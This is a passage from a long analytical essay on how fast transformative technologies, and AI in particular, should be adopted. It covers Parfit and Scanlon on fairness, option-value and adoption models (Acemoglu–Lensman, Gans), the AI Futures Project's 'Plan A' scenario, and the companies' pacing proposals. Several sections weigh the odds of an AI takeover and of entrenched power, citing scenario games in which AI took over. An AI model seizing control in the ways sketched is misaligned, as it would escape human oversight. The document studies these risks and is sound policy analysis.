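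The problem also covers fewer decisions than it seems to. It applies to the choice to industrialise, which came before the baby's conception, but not to a landlord's decision to let sewage into the well after he was born. People make many of the worst decisions in a transition while its victims are already alive, and those victims can complain that the decisions made them worse off.

### Why gladness is not a justification

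The philosopher R. Jay Wallace asks in *The View from Here* (2013) how people can be glad about events that nobody could have justified. He discusses another of Parfit's examples, in which a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. She ought to wait, since she could give a later child a much better start in life. Years later she loves her child and cannot wish she had waited, because this child would then not exist. Wallace argues that her love commits her to affirming the decision, although it was and remains a mistake.

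Wallace thinks the same is true of whole societies. People who value their own lives, and whose lives depend on past injustice, may be unable to wholeheartedly regret it. He finds this disturbing and does not think it excuses the injustice. One could reply that loving a child doesn't require being glad about everything that led to the birth, and that the mother could consistently think it would have been better to wait. But on either account, her gladness does not justify the decision.

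This matters for judgements like Cowen's about the printing press. People alive today are usually glad that Europe got printing and industry, partly because they would not exist otherwise. If Europe had never had either, different people would be alive and would probably be glad about that. Many Germans also owe their existence to the Thirty Years' War, which changed who survived and whom they married, but nobody thinks this justifies the war. Almost any history that leaves people with decent lives will produce people who are glad it happened, so their gladness can't show whether that history was good.

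Cowen could answer that he is judging how much life improved, regardless of his own existence. This is a better reason to welcome printing, but an argument about total benefits doesn't show that the people who suffered were treated fairly. Whether Britain treated its displaced cloth workers fairly depends on what Parliament and the mill owners owed them and could have done at the time. Compensation was affordable, and some of the workers had proposed a tax to pay for help. Parliament refused to help them and made frame-breaking a capital crime, which was unfair even if people two centuries later live more comfortably as a result of the new machines.

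Anyone choosing a launch date for superintelligence also cannot justify the choice by appealing to the gratitude of future people. If things turn out even tolerably well, whoever is alive then will probably be glad about whichever date was chosen.

### Small gains to many people

If we add up everyone's gains and losses, small gains can outweigh a terrible loss if enough people receive them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. On this view, we should compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them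 together.

Suppose a new loom saves ten million customers £1 a year each and costs 100,000 weavers £60 a year each. The gains come to £10 million and the losses to £6 million, so the total favours the loom. But if we compare individuals, a weaver's ruin matters far more than a customer's pound. This is an objection to using the loom without paying the weavers, not necessarily a reason to ban it, since the customers could compensate the weavers and still come out ahead.

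A strict ban on adding up gains and losses across people would forbid too much. Every large bridge saves many people a few minutes and may kill a builder. A common reply is that people should compare their prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. A small risk may be acceptable to each builder if he is well paid and also benefits from other people's bridges. That reply works less well for the weavers, since everyone could see beforehand that they would lose their livelihoods to the looms.

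Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, allow adding up different people's claims only when the claims are similar enough in seriousness. Many people's broken legs might together outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches could. It is hard to say where the line falls, because a broken leg may be close enough to death to count against it, a sprained ankle close enough to a broken leg, and so on down to a headache. Even so, this view fits most people's judgements better than always adding claims up or never doing so.

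It also distinguishes between technologies that look similar when gains and losses are added up. The Green Revolution cost some tenants their land, but it saved the lives of millions of babies, a large gain for each of them. An AI system that made shopping slightly cheaper for a billion people and ruined a hundred thousand others would be much harder to defend, at least without compensation.

In Bostrom's model, a 20-year-old can object to an early launch because it might kill her when a safer one was possible, and an 80-year-old can object to a late launch because he will probably die before it. Each could lose centuries of life, so a rule against adding up trivial benefits does not settle whose objection should prevail.

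## Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption that cannot be reversed

The launch in Bostrom's model happens once and is irreversible. Most technologies spread in stages, one firm or industry at a time, and people can sometimes give them up if they turn out badly. How easily people can give up a technology greatly affects how long they should wait before adopting it.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

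In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) imagined officials deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest when nobody knows how much the forest is worth. Clearing it has to offer more than a slightly better expected return, because it permanently gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". As OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and people will learn something useful while they wait.

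Suppose a country can adopt a new technology now or wait a year. Adopting now brings £1 billion this year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and brings another £10 billion, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and costs £20 billion. If adoption is permanent, adopting now is worth

1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 2

If the country will know by next year whether the technology is safe, it can wait and adopt only if the news is good:

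0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is better by £5 billion, which is the option value. The result changes if the country can undo its choice, if waiting causes a permanent loss, or if the country learns nothing during the year.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is permanent | 2 | 7 |
| The country can undo adoption | 8 | 7 |
| Adoption is permanent, and waiting loses 6 for good | 2 | 1 |
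| Adoption is permanent, and the country learns nothing by waiting | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the country takes the £1 billion now and drops the technology if it proves harmful. Reversibility is often a matter of degree. Adopting now is still better if the chance that the country will be unable to drop a harmful technology is below one in six.

Irreversibility alone is a weak reason for caution. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every decision is irreversible in some sense, because nobody can get the time back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it hardly matters. Both acting and waiting may also cause irreversible losses. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows exactly how much damage they will do. But companies cannot easily recover the money they spend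 on cleaner equipment, and some economists have used this to argue for waiting.

Option value can also matter less than more ordinary considerations. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified keeping somewhat more forest, but mattered much less than how people valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### Adopting one sector at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals them, and from then on the technology does more harm than good. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest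 that schools, for example, might be unable to stop students using language models even after the harm to their learning became clear.

As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that there won't be one. Suppose they start out believing there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, they would put the chance that it is dangerous at about 8%, and after 40 years at about 3%.

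A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain from using it for a year is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. If the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > p × s × [O/(r − a) + (d − 1) × N/(r − b)]

Here N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies, b and a are the rates at which those technologies grow, and r is the discount rate. The chance that the disaster strikes this year is p, and the chance that the sector then cannot switch back is s. The yearly damage after a disaster is d times the new technology's output. The part in square brackets is the total loss to a stuck sector, which would permanently lose the old technology's output and suffer more damage each year than the new technology was worth.

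The best path is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do. The safest adopt first, and more dangerous ones follow as the risk of disaster falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old. Adoption also speeds up, because each time the risk halves, society can accept roughly twice as much net damage in the next sector to adopt. After a long quiet period, many sectors can eventually switch in quick succession.

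In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. A sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt for the first 18 years and half should have adopted by about year 35.

This slow start follows partly from the assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so waiting loses very little. It would have to start 25% better before even the safest sector should adopt it immediately. But damage is a multiple of the new technology's output, so a better technology is also more dangerous. Only about 70% of sectors should therefore adopt it immediately, however much better it is at the start.

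### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, compared with about 40 if it grows by 2.6%. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old one sooner. But by year 35 only about a fifth of sectors should have adopted it, compared with half when growth is slower.

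One reason is that the possible damage grows as fast as the technology does. The other is that a delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit. When most of a technology's value lies far in the future, a few years' delay matters little compared with the risk of an irreversible disaster. Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*.

The second reason depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4%, a permanent yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. Because 3.8% is close to 4%, a small change in either number would change the 60-year figure a lot. The model cannot handle growth above the discount rate, which rules out the 10% growth in Jones's examples. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that an extra pound is worth as much to rich people as to poor ones. Under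 the Ramsey rule, faster growth across the economy would raise the discount rate too. With η at 1, the discount rate would rise by as much as growth, so this reason for delay would disappear.

The result also depends on damage growing with the technology. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that a disaster does a fixed amount of damage. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They think many of AI's dangers do grow with its abilities. That is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, since people who misuse a better tool can do more harm with it. It seems less true of lost livelihoods, since a weaver who had already lost his living to the power loom could not lose it again as looms improved.

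### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm weighs the same gains and losses but counts only the damage it will bear itself, so it adopts at a level of risk that is too high for everyone else. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count all the damage in the safest sector but less than half in the most dangerous one. With growth of 2.6%, their formula implies that every sector would adopt within about 31 years, about 12 years too early.

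Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media companies. If the sectors that could do the most harm to the public have the least to lose themselves, they will adopt first when they should adopt last.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that rapid progress can give a firm its own reason to postpone a full AI deployment, because next year's systems will be better. But a firm that would learn a lot by using AI in production may still do better to start now. A firm that does wait for a better product may stop waiting long before the public risk has fallen, because it isn't waiting to find out whether the product harms other people.

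A government could correct the firms' choices with a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore. The tax would be highest where firms ignore most of the damage and would find it hardest to switch back. If people learned about the danger faster than the technology grew, the tax would eventually fall to zero. The government would have to charge it before any disaster, because a tax cannot make a firm give up a technology it is stuck with.

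A single tax rate for the whole economy slows adoption everywhere but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. To change the order, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors that could do little damage may use the technology freely and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some such rule is better than leaving firms alone, at least when the technology suits all sectors equally and every firm ignores some of the damage. Combining the rule with a tax generally works better still.

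Poland's reforms followed a similar order, with small shops first and large firms later, though for different reasons. A bad sale of a steelworks is much harder to reverse than the failure of a shop. But Polish officials could tell which firms were large, while a government regulating AI may not know which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that nobody has good estimates of most of the numbers in their model.

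### Harms that people discover only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". Lab learning suits medicines and building materials, which researchers can test before release. A new social media algorithm, however, may look harmless in a test but change how people behave once millions use it. AI in schools might discourage students or give them a better way to learn, and a short trial may not show which.

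Gans therefore assumes that the more widely people use a technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. The table shows how learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period, compared with when nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
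|---|---|---|
| Through use | More adoption | Less for an optimist, often more for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for early adoption is strongest when people learn about a technology by using it and can stop if it proves harmful. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and people value both periods equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm and people could then stop, adoption is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 40%.

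When adoption is permanent, a middle course can be best. Gans's rule can be applied to the country that had to choose between adopting now and waiting a year. If it adopts the technology in a share x of its economy, it has a probability x of discovering any harm before it decides about the rest. Its expected gain in billions of pounds is

1 + 7x − 6x²

Doing nothing for a year is now worth only 1, because the country learns nothing. Adopting everywhere is worth 2. The best choice is to adopt in about 58% of the economy, which is worth about 3. A large trial risks permanent harm in the part that adopts, but may spare the rest of the economy that harm.

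In both models, the absence of bad news counts as good news, which is risky when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose someone in 1450 had given printing a 20% chance of causing a disaster and then updated at the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. By 1546, when Charles V invaded Protestant Germany, their estimate would have fallen to about one in 500. More use would not necessarily have revealed the danger sooner, since there were already many presses in Europe decades before Luther. Punjab's wells are a different problem, because farmers could measure the falling water table, but much of the damage was done by the time it had fallen far enough to worry them.

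Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can scale the technology back. They propose a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period. The government would adjust the cap as it learns more, and a company that knows something worrying could expand more slowly than the cap allows. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the government doesn't know what the company knows, or how much more the company stands to gain than the public. The government also has no reason to abandon the rule later. They leave open where the cap should be and how to enforce it.

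People can also make a technology easier to abandon. Gans (2024) notes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that governments replaced leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly by encouraging research on alternatives. Replacing petrol cars has been much harder. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors because the American navy had chosen that design for submarines, although an alternative may have been safer. By the time people worried about safety, the other designs were much less developed.

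This seems to be an argument for funding several kinds of AI research at once. Gans finds that it is sometimes better to put more money into the leading design, until its benefits outweigh even the harm. He also argues that making developers pay for damage afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand. That is reasonable for harms a company can afford to pay for, but no company could compensate a country for losing its democracy.

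### When temporary disruption leaves a permanent mark

The turmoil that comes with a new technology can do permanent harm, even if people are glad to keep the technology. The physical damage may be the easiest part to repair. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities devastated by bombing in the Second World War had mostly regained their earlier share of the population within about twenty years.

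The effects of institutions can last longer. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares places just inside and just outside the area where Spanish rulers forced villages to send men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households just inside the area consumed about a quarter less than those just outside.

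Post-communist Russia eventually regained its old output and life expectancy. But those who gained from the early reforms blocked further ones, and the country may have lost a chance at better government that did not return with the economic recovery.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill disputes the view that nothing anyone does now will matter in the very long run unless it causes or prevents extinction. People sometimes argue for this view because most political effects eventually fade, as rulers die and later generations change their minds. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could bring several new ways of making power last, and that they could arrive close together.

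MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* uses the settlement of space as one example. If defenders of a star system could always beat attackers, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. Even if the owners later traded or gave away some systems, the final division would depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, begins within ten years.

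A reader of the same post objected that settlements around different stars could not communicate quickly enough to remain a single culture. That is a good reason to doubt that one culture would last everywhere, but it is a weaker answer to MacAskill's point about ownership. Settlements that developed different cultures could all still descend from the group that won an early struggle on Earth, and the losers would still have nothing.

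Power could also become entrenched without anyone leaving Earth. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them. A dictator with AI police and soldiers would need far fewer people, and might not need a successor if medicine advanced as far as Bostrom hopes. A brief emergency could then put such a ruler in power for a very long time.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a slower way to lose free institutions. Governments eager for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. A few of those companies take over much of the economy and become closely tied to the security services. Until now, those in power have needed everyone else as workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and pensions. If machines can do the work and the fighting, that reason disappears, along with much of the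 pressure to support people displaced by AI.

Carvalho adds that human ability may decline. If people expect AI to outperform them, they may stop investing in difficult skills, and children will have fewer skilled adults to learn from. The economy might then shrink instead of growing rapidly. He thinks the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, when people lost their ways of life as well as their livelihoods. He presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

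The comparison has an obvious weakness, because disruptive technology was only part of what happened to indigenous people. Colonisers killed them, took their land and brought new diseases. The loss of human skill is also uncertain. Chess players kept improving after computers overtook them, partly by training with the machines, although few of them had to compete with a computer for a living. Still, the colonial case shows that the benefits of a transition can fail to reach the people it harms. The descendants of Britain's weavers eventually shared in the gains from industry, but many indigenous peoples bore heavy losses while most of the later wealth went to the societies that had displaced them.

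Delay does permanent harm too. Sunstein notes that any death is irreversible, and that includes the death of someone the technology would have saved if it had come sooner. If the new wheat and rice had come ten years later, no later harvest could have made up for the extra infant deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman count only lost output as the harm from waiting. For a technology that saves lives, a fair calculation would have to add these deaths, which could reverse the answer, as the permanent loss does in the example where waiting loses £6 billion for good.

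However, a society that waits a year can still adopt the technology the next year, whereas a permanent dictatorship takes the choice away from everyone born afterwards. If some delay would make such an outcome much less likely, this is a strong reason to accept it, even if people die as a result. How much less likely depends on what people do with the extra time. For AI, it depends largely on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

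## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario that delays superintelligence by ten years

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It describes in detail what people might do with the ten extra years. The group calls the scenario Plan A because they recommend it, not because they expect it to happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

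The same group published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superintelligence led either to human extinction or to a permanent concentration of power. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) explains why they wrote their new proposal as a story too. They believe most plans for AI stop looking workable once someone tries to describe, step by step, how the plans would succeed. The group recommends only the main measures in the scenario. The rest, including how fast the economy grows, is what they predict would follow.

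### From an agreement to superintelligence

An American president proposes the agreement in 2029, and China accepts. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. China has its own fears about social disruption and dangerous AI. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

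Neither government trusts the other, so they start by tracking the chips. Advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, and only a few factories make the chips. Companies declare the chips they own, and inspectors check. Within a year, each side is confident that the other has hidden no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Companies stop training new systems in the meantime, but people can keep using the old ones. Most other countries then join.

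Training resumes in 2030 in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on capability that the United States and China raise together. Companies must publish how they train their systems, which lets outsiders look for dangers and lets rivals in other countries catch up. Each country still regulates its own companies.

"AI 2040: Plan A" also includes a way to reverse the build-up of computing power if the agreement collapses. Otherwise, after years of building data centres, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. The two countries therefore agree to destroy whatever they have built since the deal if it breaks down. To make this credible, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. The plan favours progress through more chips over progress through new methods, because destroying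 chips would not make people forget a better method.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the governments stop allowing more capable systems. Without the slowdown, AI would have reached this level around 2030. The pause lasts until researchers learn how to make more powerful systems trustworthy, and it can go on indefinitely if they fail. In the scenario they succeed by about 2040, when regulators loosen the limits and superintelligence follows. Bostrom's model also favours a late pause, but only after a superintelligence has been built, and for about 16 months. Plan A's pause lasts about five years and comes before anyone has built one.

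### How much turmoil the plan accepts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that living through the 2030s would be "very bewildering and scary". AI as good as a human expert would be cheaper and faster, and the number of copies could double once or twice a year. Robots would then take over physical work.

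In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. Governments later limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots and making companies buy tradable permits for them. The cap is a prediction of what governments would want rather than one of the plan's main principles. They would want it partly because uneven growth is dangerous. In Alexander's example, one country grows by 150% a year and another by 100%. After ten years, the first has grown about nine times as much as the second and could easily crush it.

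According to a footnote quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. By comparison, British output per worker rose by less than 50% between 1780 and 1840.

In Plan A, only about 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours. The scenario has been revised repeatedly, and the version Hamamoto describes has employment falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. American farming took a century to shed a similar share of the workforce, while other industries were hiring. The fall in Plan A takes five years and leaves few other jobs.

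The main remedy is a citizens' dividend, a yearly payment to every American adult that the government funds mostly from the permits. In Alexander's account from July, it rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In the revised version, it starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035. These figures are adjusted for inflation but hard to interpret, because most goods become very cheap while land becomes more expensive.

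This would be far more generous than anything Britain's weavers asked for, and it would start while about half of Americans still had jobs. But it depends on Plan A's extraordinary growth. Paying $45,000 to some 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion a year, or around two-fifths of American GDP in 2025. The experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect much less growth. Even if AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, they forecast growth of about 4% a year and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. If they are right, there would be much less money for a dividend but also much less need for one. The danger would be job losses on the scale of Plan A with growth closer to 4%.

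### The authors' odds

In July, Kokotajlo said the authors' estimates of the chance that governments would adopt something like Plan A ranged from 5% to 20%. By October the range was 3% to 15%. Even if governments did adopt it, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Bostrom rejects that comparison for launching superintelligence.

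Eli Lifland, another author, estimated how Plan A and its main alternatives would turn out if the American government attempted them from early 2029. The last column gives the range of the authors' odds that each one happens.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
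| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of a takeover under Plan A, which he helped write. That is almost twice Kokotajlo's figure for catastrophe. Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is much better than plans B to D, but not at all confident in the exact numbers.

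His figures still allow a rough test of whether the delay would benefit people alive now. About 7.5% of them would die in ten years at today's death rate. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or prevent nearly all further deaths. A ten-year delay with a 72% chance of success would then give each of them about a 67% chance of benefiting, compared with 25% in a race. The delay is worse for them only if a race has more than a 67% chance of avoiding a takeover. Many people who oppose slowing down probably believe it does, and for them the deaths during the delay would be decisive.

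This test probably overstates what people would lose under Plan A, because they would not wait until 2040 for most of the benefits. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035. Kokotajlo describes human-level AI as a "sweet spot", powerful enough to transform the economy but weak enough for people to control. If he is right, the plan postpones many medical advances by about five years instead of ten.

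### The case against going slower

The authors also considered Plan S, an indefinite halt to building more capable AI. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to it and grants that it would spare people much of the social upheaval. He and Alexander give several reasons for moving faster.

They worry most that the agreement would collapse. American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. A collapse would limit how long the delay can last, but it wouldn't make each year of delay harmful. It counts against a long agreement only if the world would be worse off afterwards than if nobody had signed. Kokotajlo thinks it would be no worse off, since countries would destroy the new chips and know more about safety. If so, the risk of collapse is a reason to use the delay well but only a weak reason to shorten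 it. If the chips survive, it is a strong reason to shorten the delay.

His group's role-playing exercises illustrate the danger of wasting the delay. In roughly two of about ten games that began with a deal like Plan A, players restricted computing power so tightly that researchers learned little. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over. This is weak evidence because it comes from a few games run by people who already favoured the plan.

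Another reason is the risk of hidden projects. Alexander assumes that a government might conceal 1.5% of its computing power, and reports an AI Futures Project calculation that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with it. This risk grows with delay. But Kokotajlo admits that a hidden project would copy much of what the open ones discovered, so going faster would speed up the hidden project too.

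AI also needs less computing power over time. A system that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and nobody could then verify an agreement. The delay can last only until then, and the date is unknown. Under Plan A, governments would discourage research on more efficient methods, which could push that date back, but they would also make companies publish any they found, which could bring it forward.

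Finally, delay leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that superintelligence might have prevented, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But if these dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, ten more years adds only about one percentage point of risk, compared with the 47 points that separate Plan A from a race in Lifland's table. Over several centuries, the same yearly risk would be a serious objection to waiting. Alexander thinks a delay of decades at most would be justified.

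Together, these reasons make a better case against a delay of a century than against one of twenty years. Kokotajlo partly concedes this. He says the group's modelling gave a figure close to ten years, but that ten is also a round number, and that governments should pause for longer if people are frightened and society is in chaos. Turmoil could prolong the pause in his plan, whereas higher mortality before launch shortened the pause in Bostrom's model.

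### Politics

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects dozens of objections, many of them about politics. One critic could not imagine Canadian voters welcoming Chinese data centres, especially if the pitch was that America could easily invade Canada. Others thought China might accept equality but not a deal like Plan A's, which preserves the American lead in computing power. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought an alarmed government would simply take over the AI companies.

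The authors expect the leading companies to fight the plan, according to the unofficial *Executive summary*, but the scenario assumes a government wise enough to overrule them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on drafts, complained that this mixture makes it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism.

Mowshowitz replies that lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments also looked impossible until governments adopted them during the pandemic, which shows how quickly politics can change in an emergency. But each government could adopt those measures alone and drop them within a couple of years. Plan A would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, as well as any crisis over Taiwan. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to follow. That approach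 seems more realistic, and it would bring some of the benefit even if talks with China failed.

### Too slow or too fast

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok raised a fair challenge to the option value of waiting when he asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, a powerful 2026 model, safe. Thomas Larsen, the plan's lead author, answered that the plan is to scale quickly to expert-level AI and only then pause. Researchers could then study something close to the dangerous system, with vast numbers of expert-level AIs to help them. That answers Tabarrok's example better than it answers his other point, that governments should not take on so much power without a clear idea of the solution. The technology writer Ramez Naam similarly calls the plan's controls "profoundly authoritarian", though he accepts that its authors want the opposite.

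Much of this disagreement is about whether superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz, who thinks it is, concedes that Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence were not going to arrive before 2050. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure. He suggests that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to slowing down. This would avoid an unnecessary slowdown. But Kokotajlo points out that AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs, so AI could become very dangerous while unemployment is still low.

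Other critics want a delay of decades. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, doubts that people working with AI would find the right answers about safety. He thinks the plan's best chance is that early failures persuade leaders to switch to a full halt. In AI Futures Project's forum discussion, one contributor to the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let methods improve, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo finds such proposals reasonable but prefers to let the number of chips grow, partly because the economy would change more. For anyone worried about the transition itself, that larger change is a reason to restrict chips instead, since fewer chips and robots would give workers more time to adjust.

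### Methods that need fewer chips

Controls on data centres would fail if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One participant in the forum discussion thought this likely, and wanted to make it a crime to spread new discoveries about AI. Plan A would instead require companies to publish them.

Another participant replied that about 90% of improvements in methods depend on large amounts of computing power, and that the plan tries to slow research on new methods. A comment on Mowshowitz's post added that people have tried for years to build AI more like the brain without success, which suggests it is hard. But those failures are weaker evidence under the plan, which would supply an enormous number of expert-level AI researchers. A further reply pointed out a problem with secrecy, which is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method,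 each could run it without the other finding out.

The objection is serious because the plan has no way to reverse such a discovery. It also applies to an indefinite halt, unless governments restrict research too. A longer delay gives people more time to find the method.

### What the dividend does not cover

Plan A uses payments to address two of the harms of a fast transition. Companies pay for permits, which slows growth, and citizens receive money for their lost wages. But a permit costs the same whatever a chip or robot does, so it cannot specifically delay the most harmful uses. The single tax rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's model has the same limitation.

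"AI 2040: Plan A" leaves most of the other harms to later policy. People who no longer work have less power over their government, and a dividend makes them more dependent on it. Kokotajlo hopes that honest AI advisers and public scrutiny of AI training would help voters protect themselves, but does not claim this is enough. He gives lie detectors as an example of an invention that could help or harm voters. In the scenario, voters use them to test politicians, but rulers could use them to find disloyal officials. The plan also depends on regulators recognising dangerous systems, and he thinks it is most likely to fail because they approve one by mistake, probably in the early years.

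The dividend is much larger for Americans than for people elsewhere. When Americans receive $45,000, people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200, and when Americans receive $1 million, the others receive $9,000. "AI 2040: Plan A" calls this "a concession to political reality", and Kokotajlo would prefer equal payments in the long run. For a poor farmer in India, $9,000 a year would still be a large gain, but a South Korean factory worker who lost his job to the same robots as an American would get less than a hundredth of the American's compensation.

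## The AI companies' proposals of 2026 to pace development

Plan A needs a government that can overrule the leading AI companies, because its authors expect those companies to resist. In 2026 some of the companies' leaders began asking for a slowdown themselves, though a much milder one than Plan A's.

### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI had favoured a gradual transition for years, but it first hoped to achieve this by staging its releases. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* names "societal disruption" among the risks of AI that is generally smarter than people. The company's answer was to release weaker systems before stronger ones, so that people could get used to each system, governments could write rules, and OpenAI could find its mistakes while they were still fairly harmless.

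This is a form of Gans's learning through use. But small steps help people adapt only if there is enough time between them, which depends on how fast researchers work. If a company makes a large improvement every month and releases each one promptly, people have little time to adjust.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also raised the possibility of an international agreement to cap how much AI improves each year. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

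OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) treats AI at about the level of late 2025 separately from superintelligence. OpenAI argues that the former "should diffuse everywhere" with few new rules, because society would adapt as it did to earlier technologies. It says superintelligence might come too fast for society to adapt in this way, so governments would have to coordinate. OpenAI grants that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways", but discusses slowing down only for systems that might soon improve themselves.

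It cites the printing press as a technology that gave people time to adapt. But time helps only if people know what to prepare for. Europeans had 67 years between Gutenberg's first press and Luther's protest, and they still fought the wars of religion.

### The July statement

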